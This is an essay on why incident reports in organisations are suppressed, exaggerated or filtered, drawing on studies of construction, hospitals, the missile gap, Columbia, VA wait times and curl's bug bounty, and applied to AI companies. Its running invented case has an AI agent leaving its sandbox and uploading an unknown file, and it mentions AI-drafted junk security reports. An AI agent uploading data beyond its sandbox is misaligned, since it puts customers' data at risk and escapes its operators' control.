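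There is larger-scale evidence from construction, where Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied 37 contractors, with about 2,400 workers, who were building a semiconductor factory. They compared the injuries in the contractors' legally required logs with those reported to the project's insurance programme, and assessed each contractor's safety climate, the workers' shared sense of how seriously their employer takes safety. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, 81% of the injuries that belonged in the log were missing from it where the climate was poor, compared with 47% where it was good.

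Every injury missing from the contractors' records had reached the insurer, so somebody had reported it. An injury that a worker told nobody about would appear in neither source. The percentages therefore mostly reflect what happened after a worker spoke up, and even the contractors with better safety climates left out nearly half of the injuries. Poor safety climates may also frighten workers into keeping quiet, but this comparison doesn't show that.

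Fear may also affect reporting differently at an AI company because serious incidents can be easier to hide there. On a building site, a worker can conceal a sprained wrist but not a broken leg, so the most serious injuries tend to come out whether or not anyone is afraid. The severity of an AI incident is much harder to judge from its visible signs. In the invented case, uploading an unknown file leaves a single line in a network log, and the line looks the same whether the file held test data or customers' passwords.

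### Reports that seem pointless, and bad news

People also keep quiet because they expect nothing to come of a report. Of the 40 events that staff reported in the hospital study, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change in policy, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. A nurse who saw only the policy changes would put the chance of action at one in eight, well below the 30% that the engineer needed in the earlier example.

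The hospitals may have been right to change so little, since an investigation can rightly conclude that the existing policy is sound. But a nurse who never hears that conclusion can't tell whether anyone read her report, and this will probably affect whether she reports the next incident. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* describes a study of American workers by Pransky and colleagues, in which one reason for not reporting an injury was that managers had failed to respond to earlier reports.

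It is hard to say how common this reason is, partly because researchers have not always asked about it. The 21 reasons Moore and colleagues offered construction workers included nothing like "management would not have done anything", and the hospital administrators' explanations had no such category either. Of the hotel cleaners who had not reported an injury, 43% said that reporting it would have been too much trouble. They could have meant that the form was long, or that it seemed too long for the little it would achieve.

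Some people avoid delivering bad news even when nobody could blame them for it. The social psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the "mum effect" in 1970. In their experiment, participants learned that another person had a message to call home about either good or bad news. They were more willing to mention that the news was good than that it was bad, although they had not caused it and stood to lose nothing by passing it on. They may have wanted to avoid an awkward moment or being associated with the bad news.

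A promise not to punish reporters would do little about the mum effect, because this reluctance doesn't come from fear of punishment. In the invented case, a colleague who had nothing to do with the package server might notice the traffic and still put off telling the team lead, nine days before a launch that everyone has worked towards for months. The reluctance can recur with each person who has to pass the report on, including managers. The experiment doesn't show how strong the reluctance is at work. It may be weaker there, because an engineer who finds a leak usually has a professional duty to report it, and the participants had no such duty. It may also be stronger, because the participants didn't have to keep working with the recipient for years afterwards.

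### Bonuses for injury-free periods

Some employers try to improve safety with bonuses that give workers a financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose that each member of a ten-person crew receives $500 if nobody reports an injury for three months. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses his own $500 and costs his colleagues $4,500, so he has to consider their anger as well as his own money. The pressure is greatest near the end. In the first week, there is perhaps an even chance that someone else will later report an injury, so his report costs him $250 on average, compared with the full $500 on the last day. Once someone has reported, the bonus is gone and further reports cost nothing, so several workers may then report injuries they had been hiding.

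The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, looked for evidence that safety rewards discourage reporting. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reviewed 26 studies, six of which evaluated safety rewards. Only two of those six examined whether the rewards affected reporting, and neither found an effect. One covered rewards for safe behaviour, such as a gift card for pointing out a hazard, which should not discourage reports anyway. The other covered rewards for low injury rates, but it relied on what nurses in two states believed about reporting in their workplaces. The nurses may have misremembered, or may not have known what their colleagues had hidden.

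Several of the more than 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed nevertheless thought that such bonuses discourage reports, especially when the reward is large, the injury is easy to hide and the whole team would lose the bonus. Some explained that this is hard to test because researchers cannot identify workers who hid injuries without seeing their medical records. Three of the six studies found that rewards were associated with lower injury rates, but they did not measure the effect on reporting, so the lower rates could reflect hidden injuries rather than fewer injuries.

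The US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates in 2010, and that nearly three-quarters of those rewarded them for having no reported injuries. Pressure from customers may have contributed. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose clients had asked to see their injury rates offered such rewards, compared with 13% of the rest. The BP refinery at Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, had tied bonuses to low injury rates. An independent panel later found that its workers feared reprisals for reporting risks, but this doesn't show that the bonuses discouraged reporting or caused the explosion.

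The 2013 construction survey adds a little direct evidence. Five of the 36 workers who had failed to report an injury said they had wanted the safety bonus, and one had worried about costing his colleagues theirs. Moore and colleagues also describe a factory study by Pransky and colleagues, in which 30% of workers said an injury had cost them time or restricted their work, while the official log showed an injury for only 5%. Pransky's team partly blamed the underreporting on a reward scheme with unrealistic targets, based largely on interviews. There is good reason to expect these bonuses to suppress some reports, but no sound measurement of how many.

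An AI company can face this risk even if none of its bonuses mention safety. For example, it might have a rule that any grade 1 incident automatically stops a launch. The rule may be sensible, but a team that has gone eleven weeks without a grade 1 incident and is due to launch in the twelfth is in the same position as the crew on its last day. If one member reports an incident, everyone on the team loses something, and they all know who reported it.

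### What is different at an AI company

Many staff at AI companies hold shares in their employer, which gives them reasons for silence that nurses and pipefitters mostly lack. An engineer might worry that a delayed launch will lower the value of her shares, but losing the shares she has not yet earned outright is a bigger danger. Suppose she will receive $1 million in shares over the next few years if she stays. If an incident report takes 0.1% off their value, it costs her $1,000. If it raises her chance of dismissal by two percentage points, it costs her $20,000 on average. These amounts are invented, but they show why a small risk of retaliation can outweigh everything else she would consider. Shares also give her some reason to speak, since a scandal would hurt their value more than a delay. But she would share that benefit with all the other shareholders while bearing the risk of dismissal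 alone.

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and people move between them, so she may also fear for her reputation with her next employer. The construction workers had the same worry about contractors. This fear should be weaker among engineers whom every competitor wants to hire than among people whose speciality, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, exists at only a few firms. Confidentiality terms make it harder for her to ask a friend at another company whether an event is serious. That affects her ability to recognise incidents as well as her fear of reporting them, because one of the quickest ways to learn what counts as an incident is to hear how other people treat theirs.

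AIWI, the whistleblowing group, tells insiders to check their confidentiality agreements before raising a concern internally, and to look for equity terms that would let the company take shares back. It notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, an important US law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company. The group also cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that retaliation is common, because if nearly everyone with a concern raises it internally first, internal reporters will make up most retaliation cases even when retaliation is rare.

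The advice also applies more to accusations than to ordinary incident reports. An engineer doesn't need a lawyer to report that a package server was misconfigured, but she might want one a week later if she discovers that somebody removed the upload from her report and she has to decide whether to say so. A company could therefore receive many routine reports but none about its most serious problems.

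Some current and former employees of AI companies described similar worries in interviews with AIWI. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedures worked, presumably because asking suggests that something is wrong. Another expected that using an official channel would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Employees also suspected that a report would achieve nothing. These accounts illustrate the causes but do not measure how common they are. AIWI campaigns on the subject, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to it.

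OpenAI's revised policy for raising concerns addresses some of this on paper. According to AIWI, the company promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, which should help if staff believe nobody is listening. It also promises to check on people 30 to 45 days after their cases about retaliation, discrimination or harassment close. But the policy gives employees no way to appeal an outcome, and it does not clearly make the company's promises against retaliation legally binding. AIWI thinks well-informed insiders may still avoid the channel, especially for complaints about senior leaders.

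Automatic logs give staff a reason to report, because they make a concealed incident more likely to be discovered. A nurse who notices a colleague's slip may be the only witness, whereas an AI agent's commands usually leave a record. In the earlier arithmetic, a 10% chance of a penalty for silence added 2 to the case for reporting. If logs raise that chance to 50%, the penalty adds 10, and the engineer does better to report even if she is certain that nobody will act. But the threat of a penalty only motivates someone who realises that she has seen an incident. It can also discourage a person who has already kept quiet for a week from reporting, because a late report would draw attention to the delay.

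Logs also miss a good deal, such as a manager telling the team in a meeting to skip a test. Logging may also make people less likely to speak up, even about events that are logged. The hospital administrators suspected that some staff had stayed silent because they expected a colleague to file the report. Similarly, an engineer who knows that software monitors every run may well assume that it has already reported the incident.

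## Why teams exaggerate incidents to win staff, computing power or time

Fear and a sense of futility keep many reports from reaching an executive, but teams can also benefit from reporting incidents. A team that reports a serious incident may get two more engineers, a larger share of the company's AI chips, or another month before a launch. If the reward grows with the apparent danger, the team has an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

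### When resources follow danger

Suppose two teams in the invented company share ten new engineers a year, in proportion to the serious incidents they report. Each had five incidents, so each gets five engineers. The next year, one team raises its count to ten by splitting some incidents into several and overstating the severity of others, and it gets six or seven of the ten engineers. The other team can regain its share only by inflating its own count to ten. Each then gets five engineers again, but neither can return to honest counting alone without getting fewer. The executives also lose information, because if one team's sandboxes start to fail twice as often, its honest count will be ten, the same number it was already reporting.

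Economists call efforts to sway a decision influence activities. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) call the resulting losses influence costs in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*. Some of the loss is time, since a team lead who spends two weeks building a case for more staff can't spend them repairing sandboxes, even if everything in the case is true. Executives may also assign engineers to the wrong team. They can't stop listening to such appeals, because the people with a stake in the decision are often the only ones who know the facts.

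Milgrom (1988) argues in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that people lobby because changing jobs is costly and their contracts rarely compensate them for decisions that go against them. A safety researcher whose team loses its chips is in that position. Milgrom's remedy is to limit decision-makers' discretion, especially over choices that greatly affect who gets what but matter little to the organisation as a whole. The invented company could give each team five engineers in January and refuse to reopen the question. Neither team would then gain anything by reporting more incidents. But if one of them found in March that agents were escaping every week, the engineers it needed would stay with a team that might have little for them to do. The company can safely fix in advance who uses idle chips at weekends, but not how many engineers each team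 gets, because it can't predict how many people a future leak will need.

Requests for time differ from requests for staff or chips because delaying a launch is a setback for the whole company, so many people will look for flaws in the argument for it. Their scrutiny should catch some exaggeration, but less if only a grade 1 incident can stop a launch, because then even an engineer with honest doubts about the model has to report one to stop it.

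### Soviet missiles and the Air Force budget

In the late 1950s the American armed services competed for a defence budget that depended partly on what the Soviet Union was building. Each service had its own intelligence staff, and those staffs did most of the counting of Soviet weapons. A large Soviet force of intercontinental missiles would strengthen the case for American bombers and missiles, most of which belonged to the Air Force, and leave less money for the Army and Navy.

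In June 1961 US intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate of Soviet launchers and recorded their disagreements in its footnotes. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) reproduces those footnotes.

| Who estimated | Launchers in mid-1961 | What a high number would do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | At least 120 | Support its own missiles and bombers |
| State Department's intelligence office | 75–125 | Nothing obvious |
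| Majority view, including the CIA | 50–100 | Nothing obvious for the CIA |
| Army and Navy | No more than a few | Draw money away from them |

The correct number was about four. A later estimate that the State Department has published puts the deployment of the first Soviet intercontinental missile at only four launchers, all at one site. Day's *Of myths and missiles* also gives four.

The Air Force's estimate was too high by a factor of 30, and the Air Force stood to gain from a high number. But the majority estimate was also too high, by a factor of between 12 and 25, and the CIA did not buy missiles. If people without the Air Force's budget made nearly the same error, that budget can't explain most of the Air Force's error. However, the majority estimate may not have been independent of the Air Force. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist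 Fred Kaplan writes that the office responsible for the joint estimates had at first relied almost entirely on Air Force intelligence for its analysis of long-range bombers and missiles.

The overestimates of Soviet missiles also have an innocent explanation. A 1968 CIA paper in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) attributes them to thin evidence and the shock of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. Because the analysts could not watch most of the Soviet Union, they reasoned that finding no missile sites did not mean there were none. The CIA had its own reputation to protect when it wrote this, but the analysts' reasoning was not foolish.

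Kaplan also describes an earlier dispute that is harder to explain innocently. In the mid-1950s the Air Force assumed that a Moscow factory built its Bison bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between. The factory was evidently building them in fives, so there were about half as many bombers as the Air Force thought. When the Air Force's forecast of 500 Soviet bombers collapsed, Kaplan writes, its intelligence staff essentially changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. A high estimate can be an honest mistake, but it is more suspicious when the number stays the same after the evidence for it has gone. Even so, Kaplan thinks that nearly everyone involved sincerely believed the Soviet Union wanted a force of that size. The Arms Control Association's *The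 Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that the Air Force benefited from its estimates but that its motives are hard to establish.

The Army and Navy's low numbers were nearly right, but according to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the budgetary motive was so plain. The Navy's intelligence chief had also spent years refusing to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Discounting claims that suit the person making them is sensible on average, but here it led readers away from the most accurate estimate they had.

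In September 1961, after satellites had photographed more than half of the most likely deployment areas, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the majority estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force lowered its estimate to about 50, which was less than half its figure from three months earlier but still twice the top of the majority's range.

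### Diagnoses and bug reports that pay

American hospitals offer cleaner evidence, because the reward for recording a more serious diagnosis changed on a known date. Medicare pays a hospital a set price for each patient, based on the patient's diagnosis group. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* explains that a hospital can therefore earn more by "upcoding", which means moving a patient from a low-paying group to a high-paying one without changing the treatment. If a plain chest infection paid $4,000 and one with complications paid $5,500, a clerk who found a complication in the patient's notes would earn the hospital an extra $1,500.

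Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied a 1988 reform that substantially changed prices for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by recording patients under the diagnoses whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did so more than others. She found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with those diagnoses, although each had become more profitable. The timing makes it unlikely that patients had become sicker.

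The missile estimates could have been honest mistakes, but Dafny's comparison makes it likely that money contributed to the change. It doesn't show that each new code was false. Some of the complications were probably real, and nobody had recorded them when nothing depended on them. The same could happen in an AI company that began giving an extra engineer to any team with a grade 1 incident. A sudden rise in grade 1 incidents, with no change in what the agents' logs record, would show that the reward had affected the grading, but not whether the old or new grades were more accurate.

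Rewards for finding software flaws have produced cruder exaggeration. Curl, a free program for transferring data across the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Stenberg (2026), who founded and leads curl, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the stream of junk reports grew intense during 2025 and early 2026. People could by then get a plausible report from an AI system in minutes, so even a tiny chance of payment justified the effort. Suppose, hypothetically, that one such report in 200 earned $1,000. Each would be worth $5 on average to the sender, however many hours the maintainers spent on it. Paying only for confirmed flaws therefore does not stop people from sending false reports.

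The reporters also had a reason to exaggerate how bad each flaw was. In a talk covered by LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg called the reporters' hopes a pipe dream and added, "that's why every report is labeled critical". He tried requiring people to declare their use of AI on a form, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it said that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

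By spring the made-up reports had almost disappeared. The payments had ended, but the AI tools had also improved in the same months, so nobody can tell from this decline how much each change contributed. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post, notes that nearly every report still showed signs of AI assistance, that the volume had doubled again, and that about 15 or 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg complains that the newer reports run to hundreds of lines and are often wrong about whether a bug is a security flaw. A triage officer whose colleagues let an AI system draft their incident reports could have the same trouble telling a near miss from an incident.

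The people who wrote to curl were strangers with little to lose. An employee who invents an incident risks her job, so fabrication should be much rarer inside a company. She runs less risk if she labels a real but minor event "critical", because she can say she was being careful.

### Reporting everything to avoid blame

Some people send too many reports without wanting anything in return. Banks, for example, must tell the authorities about transactions that might involve money laundering, and they face fines if they fail to report a case. Takáts (2011) models this arrangement formally in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. The authorities use banks' reports to decide whom to investigate, so the reports help only if they distinguish suspicious transactions from the rest. When fines for missed cases are too high, banks start to report transactions they hardly suspect, and the authorities may learn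 less even though they receive more reports. If a bank reported every transaction, the authorities would learn no more than if it reported none.

Suppose an employee is fined 20 for failing to report a serious case, and the effort of filing a report is as bad for her as a fine of 1. She files whenever she sees more than a 5% chance that the case is serious, because 5% of 20 is 1. If the fine rises to 200, she files whenever the chance is above 0.5%. Her reports now include many events that she thinks are almost certainly harmless, even though she is no more suspicious and no less honest than before.

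Pressure to report does not always lead to indiscriminate reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares Italian banks' reports before and after the authorities inspected them. Inspections increased the number of reports, particularly when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. An inspector can ask why a bank missed a particular case and how it looks for others, so the bank may benefit more from improving its search than from reporting everything. An AI company is closer to Takáts's model if it punishes staff only for failing to report incidents and never asks about the quality of their reports.

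People who report incidents to protect themselves from blame are easily confused with people who report them to win staff, because both file many reports. Someone who wants protection only needs a record that she reported the event, so she can call it minor and say she doubts it matters. Someone who wants staff needs executives to believe the event is serious. A company with too many honest minor reports can sort them by severity, but sorting fails when many of the severity grades are inflated.

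### How false alarms crowd out real ones

Suppose 1,000 events happen in a year and 20 are serious. Staff flag 18 of those 20 as serious, along with either 5% or 30% of the 980 harmless events. The company has enough reviewers to check 50 flags, and they choose at random because every flag carries the same grade.

| | 5% of harmless events flagged | 30% of harmless events flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 49 | 294 |
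| All flags | 67 | 312 |
| Share of flags that are serious | 27% | 6% |
| Serious events found in 50 checks | about 13 | about 3 |

Staff noticed the same number of serious events in both cases, but in the second the reviewers missed 15 of the 18. They would have needed about 230 checks to find as many as they found with 50 in the first case. If staff had flagged nothing and the reviewers had picked 50 of the 1,000 events at random, they would have found one serious event.

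The team that causes the false alarms bears little of this harm. If ten teams have equal shares of the events and each flags 5% of its harmless ones, each team gets five of the 50 checks. If one team then raises its rate to 30%, it gets about 17 checks, and as many chances of help if reviewers also help to repair what they find. The other nine teams get fewer than four checks each, and reviewers find 10 serious events instead of 13. The nine then have good reason to raise their own rates. Once all ten flag 30%, each team is back to five checks and reviewers find three serious events.

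This result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers choose at random. If staff had graded honestly, with the 18 serious events at the top and the false alarms marked as doubtful, 50 checks would have been enough to find all 18, even among 312 flags. Real reviewers would also soon notice which teams tend to send harmless events. But reviewers who find nothing in 94 checks out of 100 are likely to read the next report less carefully.

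### The record of AI companies

Safety teams at AI companies compete for scarce resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that it had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it the promised share. OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet broken its promise, since three of the four years remained, but it had already disbanded the team by the time of the report.

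An advance allocation like the pledge should make lobbying unnecessary, but only if the team trusts the company to keep to it. A team that has to ask again for every batch of chips has the same reason to exaggerate as one that was never promised any. However, the 2024 accounts describe a shortage, not an exaggerated incident.

Outsiders more often accuse the companies of exaggerating. A company that warns that its model is dangerously capable also advertises how capable the model is, and worried legislators might pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with free, openly available models. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, replied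 that the idea of an industry conspiracy did not fit the fact that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

Hinton's reply answers the claim that only people with something to sell give such warnings, but the companies' own warnings may still have commercial motives. A warning can be both sincere and good for business. This dispute is about public statements on what AI might do, whereas incident reports go to managers, who aren't customers. Commercial motives could affect incident reports if a company began to publicise its most dramatic test results, because the team that supplied them would gain standing and perhaps staff.

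There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone at an AI company knowingly overstating an internal incident. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Internal reports are confidential, and people who leak them usually believe their company did too little, so they have no reason to leak an exaggerated one. Exaggeration is also hard to recognise afterwards. If the engineer in the invented case had written that the uploaded file contained customer data, and the company had taken the file down and rebuilt the sandbox, nobody might ever have checked what was in it. Nobody outside an AI company has a record of its severity ratings comparable to the satellite counts that revealed how wrong the American missile estimates were, or to the Medicare payment records that Dafny used to study hospitals.

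### Warnings that look exaggerated until something happens

A false alarm does not prove exaggeration either, and executives who draw too broad a lesson from the missile gap can end up dismissing accurate warnings. Wohlstetter (1974), a strategist who had warned in the 1950s that American bomber bases were vulnerable, argued that the United States expected too many Soviet missiles for about three years, then underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. He thought the belief that Americans always overestimated the threat had persisted after it stopped being true. He had his own past warnings to defend, but if he was right, anyone who decided in 1961 to discount every later estimate would have been wrong for years.

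Rare disasters make this worse, because most accurate warnings about them are not followed by a disaster. Suppose an engineer points out ten unrelated weaknesses and says that each has a 5% chance of causing a serious leak this year. Even if she is right, there is about a 60% chance that no leak happens, and she will then look like an alarmist. If she had said 50% for each and been right, the chance of no leaks would be only about one in a thousand, so if none happened, her manager could fairly conclude that she had exaggerated. He can only tell these two cases apart if she gave a number, because "this could be catastrophic" is compatible with both estimates.

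Accepting a high rate of false alarms can even be the right choice. In the worse of the two cases above, 6% of the flags were serious, so checking each flag was worthwhile if missing a serious event would cost the company more than about 17 times as much as a check. Failing to notice that an agent had sent customers' passwords to a public site could easily cost that much. Hiring more reviewers might then be a sensible response to 312 flags, but a team that had inflated its reports to get more staff would also recommend it.

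## How managers, targets and lawyers change reports on the way up

An employee who notices an incident may stay silent or exaggerate it, but once she reports it, managers decide what happens to her report. If four managers stand between her and the executives, and each passes on 80% of the serious reports he receives, the executives will see only about 41% of those reports (0.8⁴), even though every manager forwarded most of what he received.

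### How losses multiply

Gordon Tullock, an economist, described this kind of loss in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs developed the idea in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In Downs's harsher example, each official leaves out half of what he receives, and after six such cuts less than 2% of the original information remains. This can happen even when officials are honest, because executives couldn't read everything their staff write, and condensing it is a large part of a manager's job. But a manager has to choose what to leave out, and Downs thought that officials tend to play up whatever reflects well on them and play down the rest.

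An executive who wants to receive more than 41% of reports can remove a layer of management, persuade each manager to forward more, or open a parallel channel that lets reports reach her without passing through those managers.

| Arrangement | Serious reports that reach the executive |
|---|---|
| Four managers, each forwarding 80% | 41% |
| Three managers, each forwarding 80% | 51% |
| Four managers, each forwarding 90% | 66% |
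| Two separate chains of four managers, each forwarding 80% | 65% |
| One chain of four, plus a direct line that carries half of all serious reports | 70% |

The direct line does best here even though half of the reports never use it, because no manager can thin out the other half.

These figures assume that each manager drops reports independently of the others. If all four would drop the same 20%, the first one removes them and 80% of reports reach the top instead of 41%. But the missing reports may be the ones that threaten the launch, and a second chain of managers who care about the same launch would drop them too. Campos and colleagues recommend an audit function isolated from peer pressure. It could work as a parallel channel if the auditors heard from engineers directly, but it would add little if the same managers briefed them.

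### When engineers have to prove danger

In January 2003, NASA staff had several channels for raising concerns, but one manager could block them all. About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke away and struck its left wing. Photo analysts noticed this the next day. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) traced three requests for military pictures of the wing in orbit. The chief photo analyst asked a shuttle manager in person on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager telephoned another NASA manager, and Rodney Rocha, who co-led the engineers analysing the strike, emailed his superiors.

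On the seventh day a shuttle manager asked the military to start planning to take pictures of the shuttle, but NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they knew of none. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. Another manager told Rocha's co-leader that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

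The board pointed out that this reversed the usual rule, under which engineers must show that a flight is safe. The choice of rule matters most when people know little about the risk. If the chance of fatal damage could be 1% or 20%, a manager who needs proof of safety will want a picture, but one who needs proof of danger has no reason to act. In the invented company, the engineer wrote "Contents unknown" about the uploaded file. An executive who asked for proof of safety would treat the leak as serious until somebody identified the file, whereas one who asked for proof of danger would treat it as minor until somebody found customer data in it.

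An AI company can decide before an incident happens who must prove that a model is safe. Campos and colleagues propose pairing thresholds, so that if a model's test results reach a set level of danger, the developer must show that its safeguards meet a matching standard. This rule still depends on somebody reporting the test results accurately.

At NASA, managers also left out some of the engineers' doubts as they passed the findings up. At 7:00 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit, and that it was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in their damage model's test data. An hour later, McCormack summarised their work for Ham's team without their charts. He mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size and point of impact, but called the model the engineers' official tool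 and did not mention its limits. Ham restated his summary as a question of repairs after landing. The official minutes of her meeting did not mention the foam strike.

Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The managers appear to have believed what they said, so it would be wrong to call their conduct suppression. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and the engineers had concluded that their limited analysis showed no danger to the flight. CAIB faulted both managers and engineers for overconfidence.

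But the managers also had a reason to prefer a reassuring answer. NASA rules required staff to resolve serious problems before the next flight, and a delay could have made the agency miss its target date of 19 February 2004 for launching an important part of the International Space Station. Headquarters had sent staff a screensaver that counted down to that date. A few months before Columbia's flight, after another shuttle lost foam from the same part of the fuel tank, a NASA board had for the first time classified such a loss as less serious than an "In-Flight Anomaly".

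An engineer at another NASA centre filtered his results too. He simulated landings with two flat tyres, then sent the favourable results to a wide group and the worst ones only to his managers and a few colleagues.

### Targets that reward a better number

Schedule pressure makes managers prefer good news in general, and a numerical target gives them a specific number to improve. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to US veterans, aimed to see patients within 14 days. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) compared the waiting times that the VA's Phoenix hospital system had claimed for 2013 with samples of actual appointments. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes the inspectors' interim report, which made a similar comparison for 226 new patients.

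| Measure | Phoenix's figure | Inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| New patients seen within 14 days | 50% | 16% |
| Primary care appointments within 7 days of the date the patient wanted | 86% | 59% |
| Average wait of the 226 new patients | 24 days | 115 days |
| Those of the 226 who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

VA staff could shorten a patient's recorded wait without getting the patient seen any sooner. Suppose a veteran calls on 1 March and wants an appointment as soon as possible, but the next opening is on 1 June. The true wait is 92 days, but it is recorded as zero if the clerk enters 1 June as the patient's "desired date". VA policy prohibited this, but when inspectors asked 40 schedulers and supervisors, 30 said they based the desired date on when a doctor was free.

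Some clerks also printed out new patients' requests and kept them in their desks, because the recorded wait began only when a clerk made an appointment or put the patient on the official waiting list. One clerk had about 200 printouts. In April 2014 about 1,400 veterans were on the official list, and the inspectors found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it.

The figures affected people's pay. Sharon Helman, the director in Phoenix, cited them in a self-assessment that helped earn her a pay rise and an award of $8,495, about 5% of her salary. The VA later rescinded both. Doctors' performance pay depended partly on how soon they had a free appointment. However, the VA Office of Inspector General did not show that money caused the false dates. The schedulers who entered them described pressure to show waits under 14 days. At one VA site, supervisors received the names of schedulers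 who missed the goal, so schedulers changed dates to keep their names off the list. Some false dates were probably mistakes, since nearly half of the primary care schedulers in Phoenix had not finished their training.

Senior officials had plenty of warning. Regional reviewers found incorrect dates in Phoenix in January 2012, and a second review in May 2013 found that staff were still not fully following the scheduling rules. That same month, a national official waived the requirement that directors certify each year that they followed those rules. After the interim report, the acting head of the VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. The inspectors could not conclusively say that delays had caused any deaths.

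An AI company that sets a target for closing incidents quickly could see the same behaviour. If it measures the time from when someone opens a ticket, engineers can work on a problem for three weeks in a private chat, then open the ticket on the day they fix it.

A target for the number of incidents is even easier to meet dishonestly. The team in the earlier example had 20 incidents a month and reported 16. If a director asks it to bring that count down to 12, it can prevent five incidents a month, which may take months of work on its sandboxes, or it can report 60% of incidents instead of 80%, starting tomorrow.

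### Moving events into a milder category

If a target covers only serious events, a team can also lower its count by rating some events as less serious, even if it files every report. In 1994, the New York police began holding CompStat meetings, in which senior officers question local commanders about crime in their areas. John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, a criminologist, argue in *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012) that pressure from these meetings led some officers to record crimes as less serious than they were. In their survey of retired senior officers, more than 100 said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports.

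Some New York police officers reportedly searched online for cheaper versions of stolen goods. Theft in New York is usually a felony only if the property is worth more than $1,000, and the city's main crime total counts only felonies. If an officer values a stolen laptop at $900 instead of $1,100, the total is one lower.

The department disputed the survey and pointed to its own audits, which had found few errors. The survey could not show how many reports officers had changed. In 2011 the police commissioner appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the figures. Their committee reported in 2013 that officers had misclassified some crimes as less serious, and that this might appreciably affect certain reported crime rates.

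The long fall in New York's crime still appears to have been real. Franklin Zimring, a criminologist, compared police figures with health officials' counts of homicides and insurers' records of car thefts, and found similar declines. Downgrading probably distorted some categories and some comparisons between years much more than the overall trend. A murder is also harder to reclassify than a theft, because there is a body. Most AI incidents are more like thefts, since their grade depends on somebody's estimate of the damage. A company that judges its teams by their grade 2 incidents should expect a growing number of incidents to be graded just short of a 2.

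### Certifying what nobody had time to do

Sometimes a subordinate cannot satisfy a requirement honestly. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by US Army War College professors Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, cites an earlier study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. The army still expected officers to certify that their soldiers had completed the training.

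Many of the officers Wong and Gerras spoke to first denied lying, then described signing for things their units had not done. They had come to see such signatures as a formality. Wong and Gerras did not use a representative sample, so they could not estimate what share of certificates were false. But the arithmetic alone implies that some were, or that units cut the training short.

False certificates also hide the excessive requirements that lead to them. If every unit reports 100%, headquarters sees no sign that it has asked for too much and may well add another requirement. An officer who truthfully reports 86% looks worse than colleagues who did no more than he did but reported 100%.

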